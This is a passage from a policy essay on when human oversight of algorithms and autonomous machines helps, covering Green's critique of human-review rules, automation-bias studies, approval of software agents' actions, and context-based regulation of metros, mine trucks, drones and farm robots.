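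After the committee met three times, staff proposed four options. The state could allow only small, slow machines near people, require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing, approve each machine before it is sold, or leave the rule unchanged. Miiller expects that individual approvals would overwhelm Cal/OSHA, and investors warn that young companies can't survive a wait of a year or more. Of the four, supervised testing would do the most to fill the gap in the evidence, particularly if the observer could see the crew and had a remote stop button.

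By 31 August 2026, the board had given no formal notice of a new rule, according to The Mendocino Voice.

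## Checking AI output when there is time to review it

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies require, even with time to think. He examined 41 policies and guidance documents from around the world. Many governments have written rules on the assumption that a human check works much better at a desk than in a car, where the supervisor has only seconds to act. An official deciding a benefit claim, for example, can read the file twice and ask a colleague.

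### Green's two flaws

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another fourteen rely on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. They include Canada's directive and the manuals for software that predicts which American defendants will be arrested again. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that the reviewer can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and doesn't depend on it.

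According to Green, the first flaw is that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign off as a formality. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often override the algorithm, but mostly to detain people it recommended releasing, and several studies found them harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust its wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

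A judge who detains someone the algorithm would release may have misjudged the risk, or may know of a threat to a witness that the score leaves out. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a similar problem in hiring. A developer may define fairness by a statistical measure, while EU non-discrimination law depends more on context and judges' intuition. If a recruiter overrules a ranking that the developer calls fair, we have to settle what the fair outcome was before we can tell whether she was biased. This uncertainty makes it hard to call every override a mistake, but it doesn't easily explain why judges treat defendants with equal scores differently by race.

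The second flaw Green identifies is that a human check makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's worries about error and bias return.

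Human review also shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who check its output, as in a moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a false face match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The investigators had been careless, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to use a system that he had admitted was wrong 96 percent of the time.

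### Institutional oversight, and objections to it

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, rather than remove the reviewers and leave the algorithm running. The justification depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide, using the algorithm only as far as research shows it improves their decisions.

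If the agency plans a human check, it must test that check too, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the work. It must then publish the results and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this approval step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

These tests would supply the comparison that Canada's rules lack. But they would take time and money, and a small agency might struggle to run two rounds of experiments. Until the tests are finished, officials keep deciding without AI, so Green's default is safe only if they decide reasonably well on their own.

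Testing also can't settle whether an agency should be doing something at all. Green points out that reviewers who caught every error in a surveillance tool would make it harder to oppose. This is a good reason to require public approval, though it is more an objection to surveillance than to human review.

### When a person improves on the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best summary of how people and AI perform together. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human-in-the-loop rules.

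They expressed each difference as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combination beat people alone ($g = 0.64$) but did worse than the better of the two working alone ($g = -0.23$, with a 95 percent interval from $-0.39$ to $-0.07$). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$).

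So an agency that gives its officials a decent algorithm will probably get better decisions than before, which counts against Green's preference for having people decide alone by default. But if lawmakers add an official to an algorithm that already outperforms the official, decisions will probably get worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that produced both results with the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

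| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

A little algebra shows what the people did differently. Let the AI be right in a share $a$ of cases and an unaided person in a share $h$, and suppose that their errors are independent. Exactly one of them is right in a share

$$d = a(1-h) + h(1-a)$$

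If the person picks the right answer in a fraction $r$ of those cases, and neither spoils the cases where both are right nor rescues those where both are wrong, the joint accuracy is

$$J = ah + rd$$

In the bird task, a joint accuracy of 90 percent means that when only the person or only the AI was right, people chose the right answer about 86 percent of the time. For the hotel reviews, the figure is about 60 percent, although always deferring to the AI would have scored 69 percent in those cases. These figures are rough because they assume that people and the AI make errors independently, whereas a blurred photograph is hard for both. But they fit Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

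Human review can also help outside the laboratory. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and Green cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many of its errors. They could probably do this because they also had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, which helped them recognise scores that made no sense.

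### A chance to learn

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

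With this feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone ($g = 0.12$), and without it slightly worse ($g = -0.17$), though neither estimate is clearly different from zero. When the AI gave explanations, the gain with feedback was larger ($g = 0.30$), and so was the loss without it ($g = -0.31$). An explanation may sound persuasive even when the AI is wrong, so people need to see results before they can judge how much weight to give it.

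This is the best reply to Green's pessimism, but Berger and colleagues concede that it rests on correlations. No experiment in the collection tested it by giving feedback to some participants and withholding it from others. People may also fail to learn. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine accepts that human oversight sometimes works, but it describes an experiment by its writers in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

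### A biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the main things the EU's AI Act expects it to do. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

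One group decided without AI advice. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and so favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either AI very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

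Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. A reviewer can therefore reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias, because the bias lies in which suggestions she accepts.

In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The interviews involved only 13 volunteers. The experiment used small payments and artificial jobs, so recruiters who have to work with the people they hire may take more care. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which participants followed the bias in simulated AI suggestions more closely. People deferred to the AI to different degrees in the two experiments,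 but its bias affected their final choices in both.

### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

Radiologists have long training and can see the image themselves, so they should be better able to catch an error than a recruiter with six facts about an applicant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a test of this by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

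| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists didn't have to hurry as a driver does, yet even the most experienced got fewer than half of the images right when the system's suggestion was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, probably because experienced radiologists had stronger opinions of their own to weigh against the suggestion. But the system was simulated and was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept in a product, so the percentages don't apply directly to practice.

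These results show how badly a wrong suggestion can mislead, and not whether AI advice does more harm than good overall. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* comes closer to answering that, because participants judged each X-ray image before they saw any feedback from the AI. Afterwards their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share $q$ of cases, the feedback improves average accuracy when

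$$13.4q > 4.8(1-q)$$

which is true if the AI is right more than about 26 percent of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold is about 42 percent. Any AI worth buying would pass.

Average accuracy can rise even when people make more of the errors that matter most. The students' accuracy improved by 4.4 points overall but fell by 3.4 points on images that showed disease.

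It is also hard to tell from a changed answer whether a doctor looked at the image again or deferred to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their ratings after seeing the AI's output. Some had looked again and found something they had missed, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. In both cases, a hospital's records would show only that the doctor ended up agreeing with the AI.

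### Approving a software agent's actions

A software agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a company's code. It may ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. That step then can't go ahead until the user approves it, and she can take as long as she likes to answer.

A high approval rate is as hard to interpret here as a low override rate in a government office. Let $e$ be the share of requests that she ought to refuse, $c$ the share of those that she does refuse, and $f$ the share of good requests that she refuses by mistake. Her refusal rate is

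$$R = ec + (1-e)f$$

Two users can each approve about 95 percent of an agent's requests and let through very different numbers of bad ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of one agent's requests are bad, and that a careful user refuses 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the good ones. She lets through 5 bad requests out of every thousand she reviews. If another user's agent makes bad requests 30 percent of the time and he refuses only 15 percent of those, he lets through 255 out of every thousand.

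The overall rate also mixes very different actions. A user can reasonably give little thought to approving a request to read a file, or a change they can undo and plan to check later. Approving the deletion of a database just as quickly would be much better evidence of carelessness. A developer who wants to know how well people review should therefore group requests by how much damage they could do, then check a sample of the approved ones.

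### Is anyone owed a human decision?

Some people believe that anyone subject to a serious decision is owed a human decision-maker, even if a machine would be more accurate. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, cite an argument that equality requires decision-makers and those they judge to be able, in principle, to change places. A risk score, unlike a judge, could never stand trial. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, thinks people want to argue with whoever decides about them and to hear reasons they could accept. Experiments can't refute these arguments because they don't depend on error rates.

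Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to avoid solely automated decisions. The right applies only to decisions that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way, and it has exceptions for necessity, special legal authorisation and explicit consent. Because a person can consent to an automated decision, the right works more like a protection she can give up than a general ban.

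A right to a human decision means little if the human only appears to decide. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish between whether a person actually influences individual cases and whether the people affected believe someone does.

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **People believe a human is involved** | "Manifest humanity", such as a traditional court hearing | "Skeuomorphic humanity", such as a chatbot that seems human |
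| **People believe it is automated** | "Faux automation", such as a robot that a distant worker secretly steers | "Full automation", such as a lottery |

When an AI system rejects an application and an official signs the refusal letter without opening the file, the letter may be accurate, but it misleads the applicant about whom she has to persuade if she wants to contest the decision. It also misleads voters, who can't debate whether to automate a decision that they think people still make. EU guidance from 2018 is meant to prevent this. It requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture doesn't count as review. But the applicant can't easily find out which kind of review she got.

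The claim to a human decision is most convincing when the decision depends on a person's circumstances, as a prison sentence does, and weaker when an official only applies a clear rule. Suppose officials refuse 15 percent of valid benefit claims and software refuses 5 percent. Requiring a human decision would then deny ten more of every hundred eligible claimants the money they are entitled to, and many of them would probably rather be paid than have a human decide.

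### Lobel's case for keeping people out

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that law should sometimes require automation and even forbid human intervention. In her view, lawmakers judge AI against an ideal and forget to compare it with people, whose decisions are also inconsistent, biased and hard to explain. She wants them to compare the two on current performance, how many people each can serve, how opaque each is, how easily others can trace its failures, how fast it can improve, and who is liable. If the machine does better, she argues, people should have a right to demand it and institutions should have a duty to use it.

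In some places, people who qualify to have their criminal records cleared have to apply themselves. Automation would shift that work to the state. If eligibility depends only on fixed facts, such as the offence and the time since conviction, there is no judgement to make, and requiring an official's approval would mainly add delay.

Lobel's example from aviation is weaker evidence. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot, and she presents this as an established rule for keeping humans out of the loop. But the pilots are still on board and can intervene, so they are on the loop. The rule shows that a regulator can require a machine to do the flying, but not that human supervision is unnecessary.

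The meta-analysis supports Lobel where the AI is clearly better and the right answer is easy to define. Neither condition clearly holds in criminal justice. Lobel claims that algorithms such as COMPAS reduce racial bias overall, while Green cites studies in which judges who used risk scores widened racial gaps. Both could be right if the scores are less biased than the judges who apply them selectively. That would be a reason to limit overrides, but a prediction of arrest still can't determine how much punishment someone deserves.

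A duty to automate also needs a reliable way to show that the machine is better. Michigan's MiDAS made far more errors without human reviewers than with them, and a ban on intervention would have left the people it accused with nobody to correct its mistakes. Lobel could fairly answer that such a system would never qualify, but to know that in advance, an agency would need much the same tests that Green proposes. Both Green and Lobel would let good software decide cases that need little discretion. They disagree mainly about who should have to produce the evidence. Green would ask the agency that wants to automate, and Lobel would put more pressure on one that doesn't.

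An agency could also automate the first decision and let people appeal to an official. Green objects that claimants have already suffered by the time they appeal, and that many lack the knowledge or money to do so. Automatically sending every serious refusal to an official before it takes effect would avoid most of that problem. The official would still need to hear from the claimant, who may be the only person who knows that the income on file belongs to somebody else.

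### What a real review needs

*Independent information* gives the reviewer a way to catch the software's mistakes. She might interview the applicant, read a document the software didn't use, or examine the patient. If she has only the same data as the software, she can record her own decision before she sees the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which deciding first improved joint decisions. It takes longer, because she has to do the whole task herself.

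Clyde thinks that allowing time for review defeats the purpose of automation, since an agency with enough staff to review every decision properly could have those staff make the decisions themselves. His objection applies to reviewing every decision. An official who handles 200 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has just over two minutes for each. If a proper review takes fifteen minutes, she can review only thirty a day, so the agency should select the most harmful refusals, the cases where the software is least certain, and a random sample to catch errors the software makes with high confidence.

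A reviewer's *authority* depends on how much work it takes to override the software, as well as on having permission to do so. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This discourages arbitrary overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier than disagreeing. Asking reviewers for a short reason when they confirm a serious refusal would make the effort more equal.

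*Feedback* is difficult to provide because mistakes in many decisions stay hidden. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. As with remote assistants, an agency can partly make up for this by testing reviewers on old cases with known outcomes. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

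The agency should also *measure the override rate*, but not set a target for it. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But a reviewer could meet a target by overturning decisions at random, and the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment constantly departed from the AI without stopping its bias. Re-deciding a sample of cases blind, as Canadian departments could, would help the agency estimate separately how often reviewers overturn wrong recommendations and how often they overturn right ones.

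A study can also compare the same people with and without the software. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used this design with nine radiologists, who each read twenty brain scans both ways, at least four weeks apart.

For a yes-or-no decision, in the notation used for software agents, the review reduces errors only if

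$$ec > (1-e)f$$

As the software improves, its error rate $e$ falls, and it becomes harder for a reviewer to correct more errors than she introduces. Suppose the software errs in 2 percent of cases, and a reviewer catches half of those errors but also overturns 2 percent of the correct decisions. In every thousand cases, she corrects 10 errors and introduces about 20.

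## Does operating context matter more than impact level?

If a reviewer at a desk makes too many mistakes, her agency can give her more time for each file. Nobody can do that for the supervisor of a moving vehicle, because its speed and surroundings determine how long she has. This difference is the basis of an argument about which vehicles need a human:

1. Requiring a human reduces harm only if that person can notice a problem, judge it well, and act on it with authority and in time.
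2. For vehicles, the operating context largely settles whether anyone can.
3. An impact level grades how bad a failure would be, and not whether a person could prevent it.
4. Context is therefore the better guide to whether to require a human, while impact should set how much proof of safety a regulator demands.

The conditions for useful supervision come from human-factors research. Bainbridge's work supports the claim about context, because she matched the remedy to how quickly a process can go wrong. Crootof and colleagues also call the question of when a machine should decide "context-specific".

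The Australian Computer Society's *ACS response Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) makes a similar point about organisations that use AI in their decisions. It criticises the government's proposals because they assess the AI system instead of the decision it affects. A florist can manage a wet shop floor with a mop and a simple checklist because the hazard is familiar, while an airline pilot needs structured checklists and training for the particular cockpit. The society still wants risk assessment to be included, and it was not writing about vehicles.

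Aviation regulators come closest to the conclusion about proof, because they require more evidence from drone operators who fly over more people. None of these sources makes the whole argument. The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that a person could intervene in a given setting to saying that the law should require one.

### Where a supervisor is most useful

A supervisor has plenty of time to stop a machine in an open, empty field, but there is nobody for her to save. Suppose the software fails dangerously $f$ times an hour, each failure would kill $S$ people, and the supervisor prevents a share $p$ of those failures. If she also causes $h$ deaths an hour, through wrong interventions or because the job puts her own life at risk, the number of deaths she prevents per hour is

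$$B = fSp - h$$

An impact level mainly measures $S$, while context strongly affects both $f$ and $p$, often in ways that offset each other. In the empty field, $p$ is high, but $f$ is close to zero because a software error there rarely endangers anyone. A street lined with parked vans raises $f$, but $p$ is close to zero in the emergencies that matter most. The supervisor is most useful between these extremes, for example beside a slow machine while a crew works in clear view.

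Context also sets only an upper limit on $p$. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death in Tempe, for example, but the one on duty was streaming a television show. Context can therefore rule out supervision as a safeguard, but can't establish that it will work.

### A small chance of preventing a disaster

A supervisor who rarely prevents failures may not be worth the cost, even when a failure could kill hundreds of people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, each failure would kill 200 people, and a supervisor who costs £30 an hour prevents 5 percent of failures. The supervisor would save an average of one life per million hours, at a cost of £30 million. Transport agencies normally spend far less than that to prevent a death, so the money would probably save more people elsewhere.

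If the same system failed once every 100,000 hours, a supervisor would save one life per £300,000 spent, which is good value. But 95 percent of the disasters would still happen, so a regulator should not allow such a system to carry passengers, even with a supervisor.

The objection is stronger when nobody knows the failure rate. A new system might fail once in 10 million hours or once in 100,000, and only experience can show which. That uncertainty justifies having a supervisor during testing, preferably with few people exposed, even if she would prevent only some of the failures, but it no longer applies once good evidence shows that failures are very rare.

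### Driverless metros

A metro train can carry several hundred people, so it would rank near the top of a scale based on severity. Yet line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since 1998, and Copenhagen's metro since 2002. Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep most people off the track, and the signalling system keeps the trains apart.

These trains can do without a driver mainly because the closed track removes most of the hazards a driver would watch for. In a curved tunnel, a driver also often couldn't see far enough ahead to stop in time. At 80 km/h, a train needs about 206 metres to stop, assuming it brakes at 1.2 m/s².

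The number of passengers still matters, because it justifies requiring very strong evidence that the signalling and brakes work and that a fault stops the train. It also justifies having staff who can evacuate a tunnel.

In May 2021, a collision on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line injured more than 200 people. One train was running automatically with passengers aboard. An employee was manually driving the other train, which was empty, and Malaysia's transport minister said he had driven it in the wrong direction. The crash shows that adding a human to a closed system can introduce a hazard the system was built to exclude, though a single crash doesn't show that manual driving is generally more dangerous.

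### Mine trucks

A loaded mining truck can weigh more than 400 tonnes, enough to crush a pickup and everyone in it. Companies in Western Australia nevertheless run these trucks without drivers, and Rio Tinto supervises its trucks from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from its mines. The companies decide who may enter the mines, and they fit the vehicles that people drive there with equipment that lets the control system track them.

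A mining company creates this context and has to maintain it, whereas a farmer may just happen to have an empty field. Western Australia's mines regulator has reported a collision between a driverless truck and a water cart driven by a person, so the industry's claim of millions of miles without a reported incident needs qualifying.

The truck's weight is a good reason to demand proof that access control works, such as records of how often a vehicle enters without its tracking equipment. Putting someone in the cab would improve safety less, because the people most at risk are in other vehicles, which the control system can detect from much further away than a driver can.

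### One drone in four places

Drone regulators have a detailed method that takes operating context into account. *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, describes ten steps for deciding how much evidence of safety a drone operator must provide. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted version 2.5 of the method in September 2025 through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). Britain's own version took effect on 23 April 2025, according to Mortimer's *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025).

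Suppose an operator wants to survey land with a drone that has a 2.5-metre wingspan and a top speed of 30 m/s. She first looks up its ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and the population density below. She has to use the density of the most crowded part of the area, including a buffer around it where the drone might fall. If she has no reliable population map, she can use the descriptions in EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which put large farm parcels in the band below 5 people per square kilometre and most city centres in the band below 50,000.

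She then works out how likely the drone is to meet an aircraft with people aboard. The ground and air classes together determine an assurance level from I to VI. The table assumes that the air risk is low but not negligible in all four places, and that she has taken no special precautions.

| Place | People per km² | Ground risk class | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed test site | Only people involved in the flight | 1 | II |
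| Large farm parcels | Under 5 | 3 | II |
| Suburb | Under 5,000 | 6 | V |
| City centre | Under 50,000 | 7 | VI |

The assurance level determines how strictly she must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover matters such as the drone's design, its maintenance and human error. The drone could kill someone anywhere people are present, but she needs far stronger evidence to fly it over a city than over a farm.

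A simplified calculation shows why. JARUS aims for less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If the operator loses control $\lambda$ times an hour, a crash kills everyone within an area $A$, and there are $\rho$ people per unit of area, then

$$\lambda A \rho < 10^{-6}$$

Suppose $A$ is 10 square metres and nobody is under a roof. The operator can then lose control about once every 50 hours where there are 5 people per square kilometre, but only about once every 500,000 hours where there are 50,000.

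Aircraft size and population density have similar effects in EASA's table of ground risk classes. Replacing a 1-metre drone with a 40-metre aircraft adds four classes, and so does moving from large farms to a city centre. But a 40-metre aircraft over ground the operator keeps clear of people is in class 3, while a 1-metre drone over scattered houses is in class 4, so keeping people out can matter more than a very large difference in aircraft size.

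Low impact can matter more than context. A drone that weighs 250 grams or less and flies no faster than 25 m/s is in class 1 almost anywhere, although EASA makes an exception for crowds.

### Credit for human observers

Under SORA, an operator can lower the ground risk class by one if it posts people to watch the ground. One class usually represents about a 90 percent cut in the number of people at risk. For the farm flight in the table, this would reduce the class from 3 to 2, but the assurance level would stay at II. In the city, it would reduce the assurance level from VI to V. The operator would have to show that the observers achieve that cut in the number of people at risk, which would be difficult in a city centre, where the pilot may have no empty ground to steer towards.

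A pilot who keeps the drone in sight can also lower the air risk class by one in most cases. JARUS assumes that an observer can't spot other aircraft more than two nautical miles (3.7 km) away. If observers are posted away from the pilot, their warnings should reach the pilot in less than 15 seconds. The credit an operator gets for human help is therefore limited by what a person can see and how quickly they can pass it on.

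This supports the claim that the value of having a person in the loop depends on context. But SORA applies at every level of automation and uses context mainly to set the amount of proof, a role the four-step argument gives to impact. The argument's conclusion should therefore be corrected to say that impact and context should together determine how much proof a regulator demands, and that context should also help decide whether a person could help.

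A regulator would need to change the method before using it for farm machines. It measures risk only to people who are not involved in the operation, and a "controlled" area may contain involved people. If a farm counted its briefed pickers as involved, a crowded orchard row could get the same grade as an empty field.

### When the context changes

A drone can drift out of its planned area, so the operator also has to consider the surrounding area. This extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km. For the survey drone, that distance is 5.4 km. Suppose it is flying at level II, there are no very large crowds nearby, and the operator can't count on roofs to protect people. The safeguards that keep the drone inside its planned area, called containment, must then meet a low standard if the surroundings average fewer than 500 people per square kilometre,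 a medium standard below 5,000, and a high standard below 50,000.

The same reasoning applies to farm machines. A virtual fence separating a driverless tractor from another wheat field needs less proof that it works than one separating the tractor from a school playground.

A tractor that deliberately leaves its field for a public road is harder to regulate. A regulator could apply the rules for the most dangerous part of the job to the whole job, just as operators using SORA grade a flight by its most crowded section. This is simple, but a farmer would need road-standard software for a machine that spends ten minutes a day on public roads.

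It would usually be better for the tractor to work the field with nobody aboard, then stop at the gate and wait for a driver to climb in and drive it down the road. Because the tractor is standing still during the handover, the driver can take as long as she needs to look around.

### Does a good impact assessment already cover this?

Defenders of impact levels can reply that a good assessment already includes likelihood and setting. JARUS uses a standard aviation definition of risk, which combines how often an event happens with how severe it is. Canada's questionnaire covers more than severity, and the EU's AI Act requires oversight measures to suit the context of use. This makes the contrast between impact and context less sharp.

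How likely a system is to cause harm doesn't determine how likely a person is to prevent it. Two machines might each kill one person per million hours if unsupervised, but one fails within half a second while the other drifts towards danger for half an hour. Any grade based only on frequency and severity would be the same for both, although a supervisor could save lives only with the second machine.

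A government could add questions about warning time and safe stopping to its questionnaire. If the answers helped decide whether to require a human, the government would be using the context test under the name "impact level".

### Tiers are easier to enforce

An inspector can read a truck's weight from its papers, but has to visit an orchard to see whether anyone is picking fruit. Rules that change from place to place can also confuse the people who must follow them.

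Both problems arise with Part 108, a rule that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025 to allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Drones would normally have the right of way over aircraft with people aboard, but *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) lists exceptions. Drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position and to any aircraft using an airport or heliport. They would also have to give way in the controlled airspace around busier airports and above "Category 5" areas, the FAA's most densely populated class. Many commenters objected that different rules in different areas would be complicated and confusing. A pilot whose aircraft doesn't broadcast its position might have the right of way above a dense district and lose it a minute later above a quieter one.

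The population exception remains a proposal until the FAA publishes the final rule. The agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue it, and White House officials have been reviewing it since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The Department of Transportation's chief of staff says in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* that the final rule will closely resemble what the public has already seen.

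European drone regulators reduce the burden by publishing standard scenarios. An operator whose flight fits one can follow its fixed conditions instead of completing all ten steps. A farm regulator could publish a scenario for a slow machine in a closed field that somebody has checked that day. This would be nearly as predictable as a weight limit, though an inspector would still need a way to confirm the check, such as a time-stamped record.

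### A named person without a driver's seat

People may still want someone to answer for a death, even if nobody could have prevented it in the moment. Accountability is a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't require a supervisor beside the controls. If a drone flight needs several remote pilots, JARUS makes one of them responsible as pilot in command. For a fleet of vehicles, a regulator could name a manager with the power to ground the fleet, lower its speed or close a route to prevent another death.

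### A decision procedure

A regulator could combine context and impact in five steps:

1. Estimate how bad a failure could be, how often it might happen and who would suffer. Use this to set how much proof of safety the company must provide.
2. Divide the job wherever the speed, the people nearby or the consequences of stopping change.
3. For each part, identify the dangers that the machine may not handle, and find out whether a person would have time to notice, understand and prevent them.
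4. If she would, and if she would prevent enough harm to justify her cost and her own exposure to danger, require her and specify her tools and workload. If she wouldn't, make the company slow the machine, keep people away or prove that it is safe alone. If it can't, refuse permission.
5. Name somebody who answers for the operation, and list the changes that end the permission.

A robotaxi could kill a stranger on any trip, so the company should provide strong evidence from tests and many miles of driving that the car is safe. A supervisor usually can't prevent the fastest-developing emergencies while the car is moving through a busy street. The company may still need a safety driver while it collects the evidence, with a camera and short shifts to keep her attentive. After that, the regulator should rely on the software and on lower speeds where children might run into the road. Once the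 car has stopped, a remote assistant can help, if the company has enough of them to handle a city-wide power cut.

A field robot that treats vines at night is lighter and slower than a robotaxi, and the rows are normally empty. The manufacturer should still have to prove that the robot detects people and stops, but the farmer needn't keep anyone on site once somebody has checked that the rows are empty. When pickers arrive in the morning, the farmer should have to either move the robot elsewhere or have someone walk nearby with a stop button and a clear view of the crew. If the robot stays, it should move slowly enough to give that person several seconds to press the button. If the robot has to cross a public road, somebody should drive it across or carry it on a trailer.
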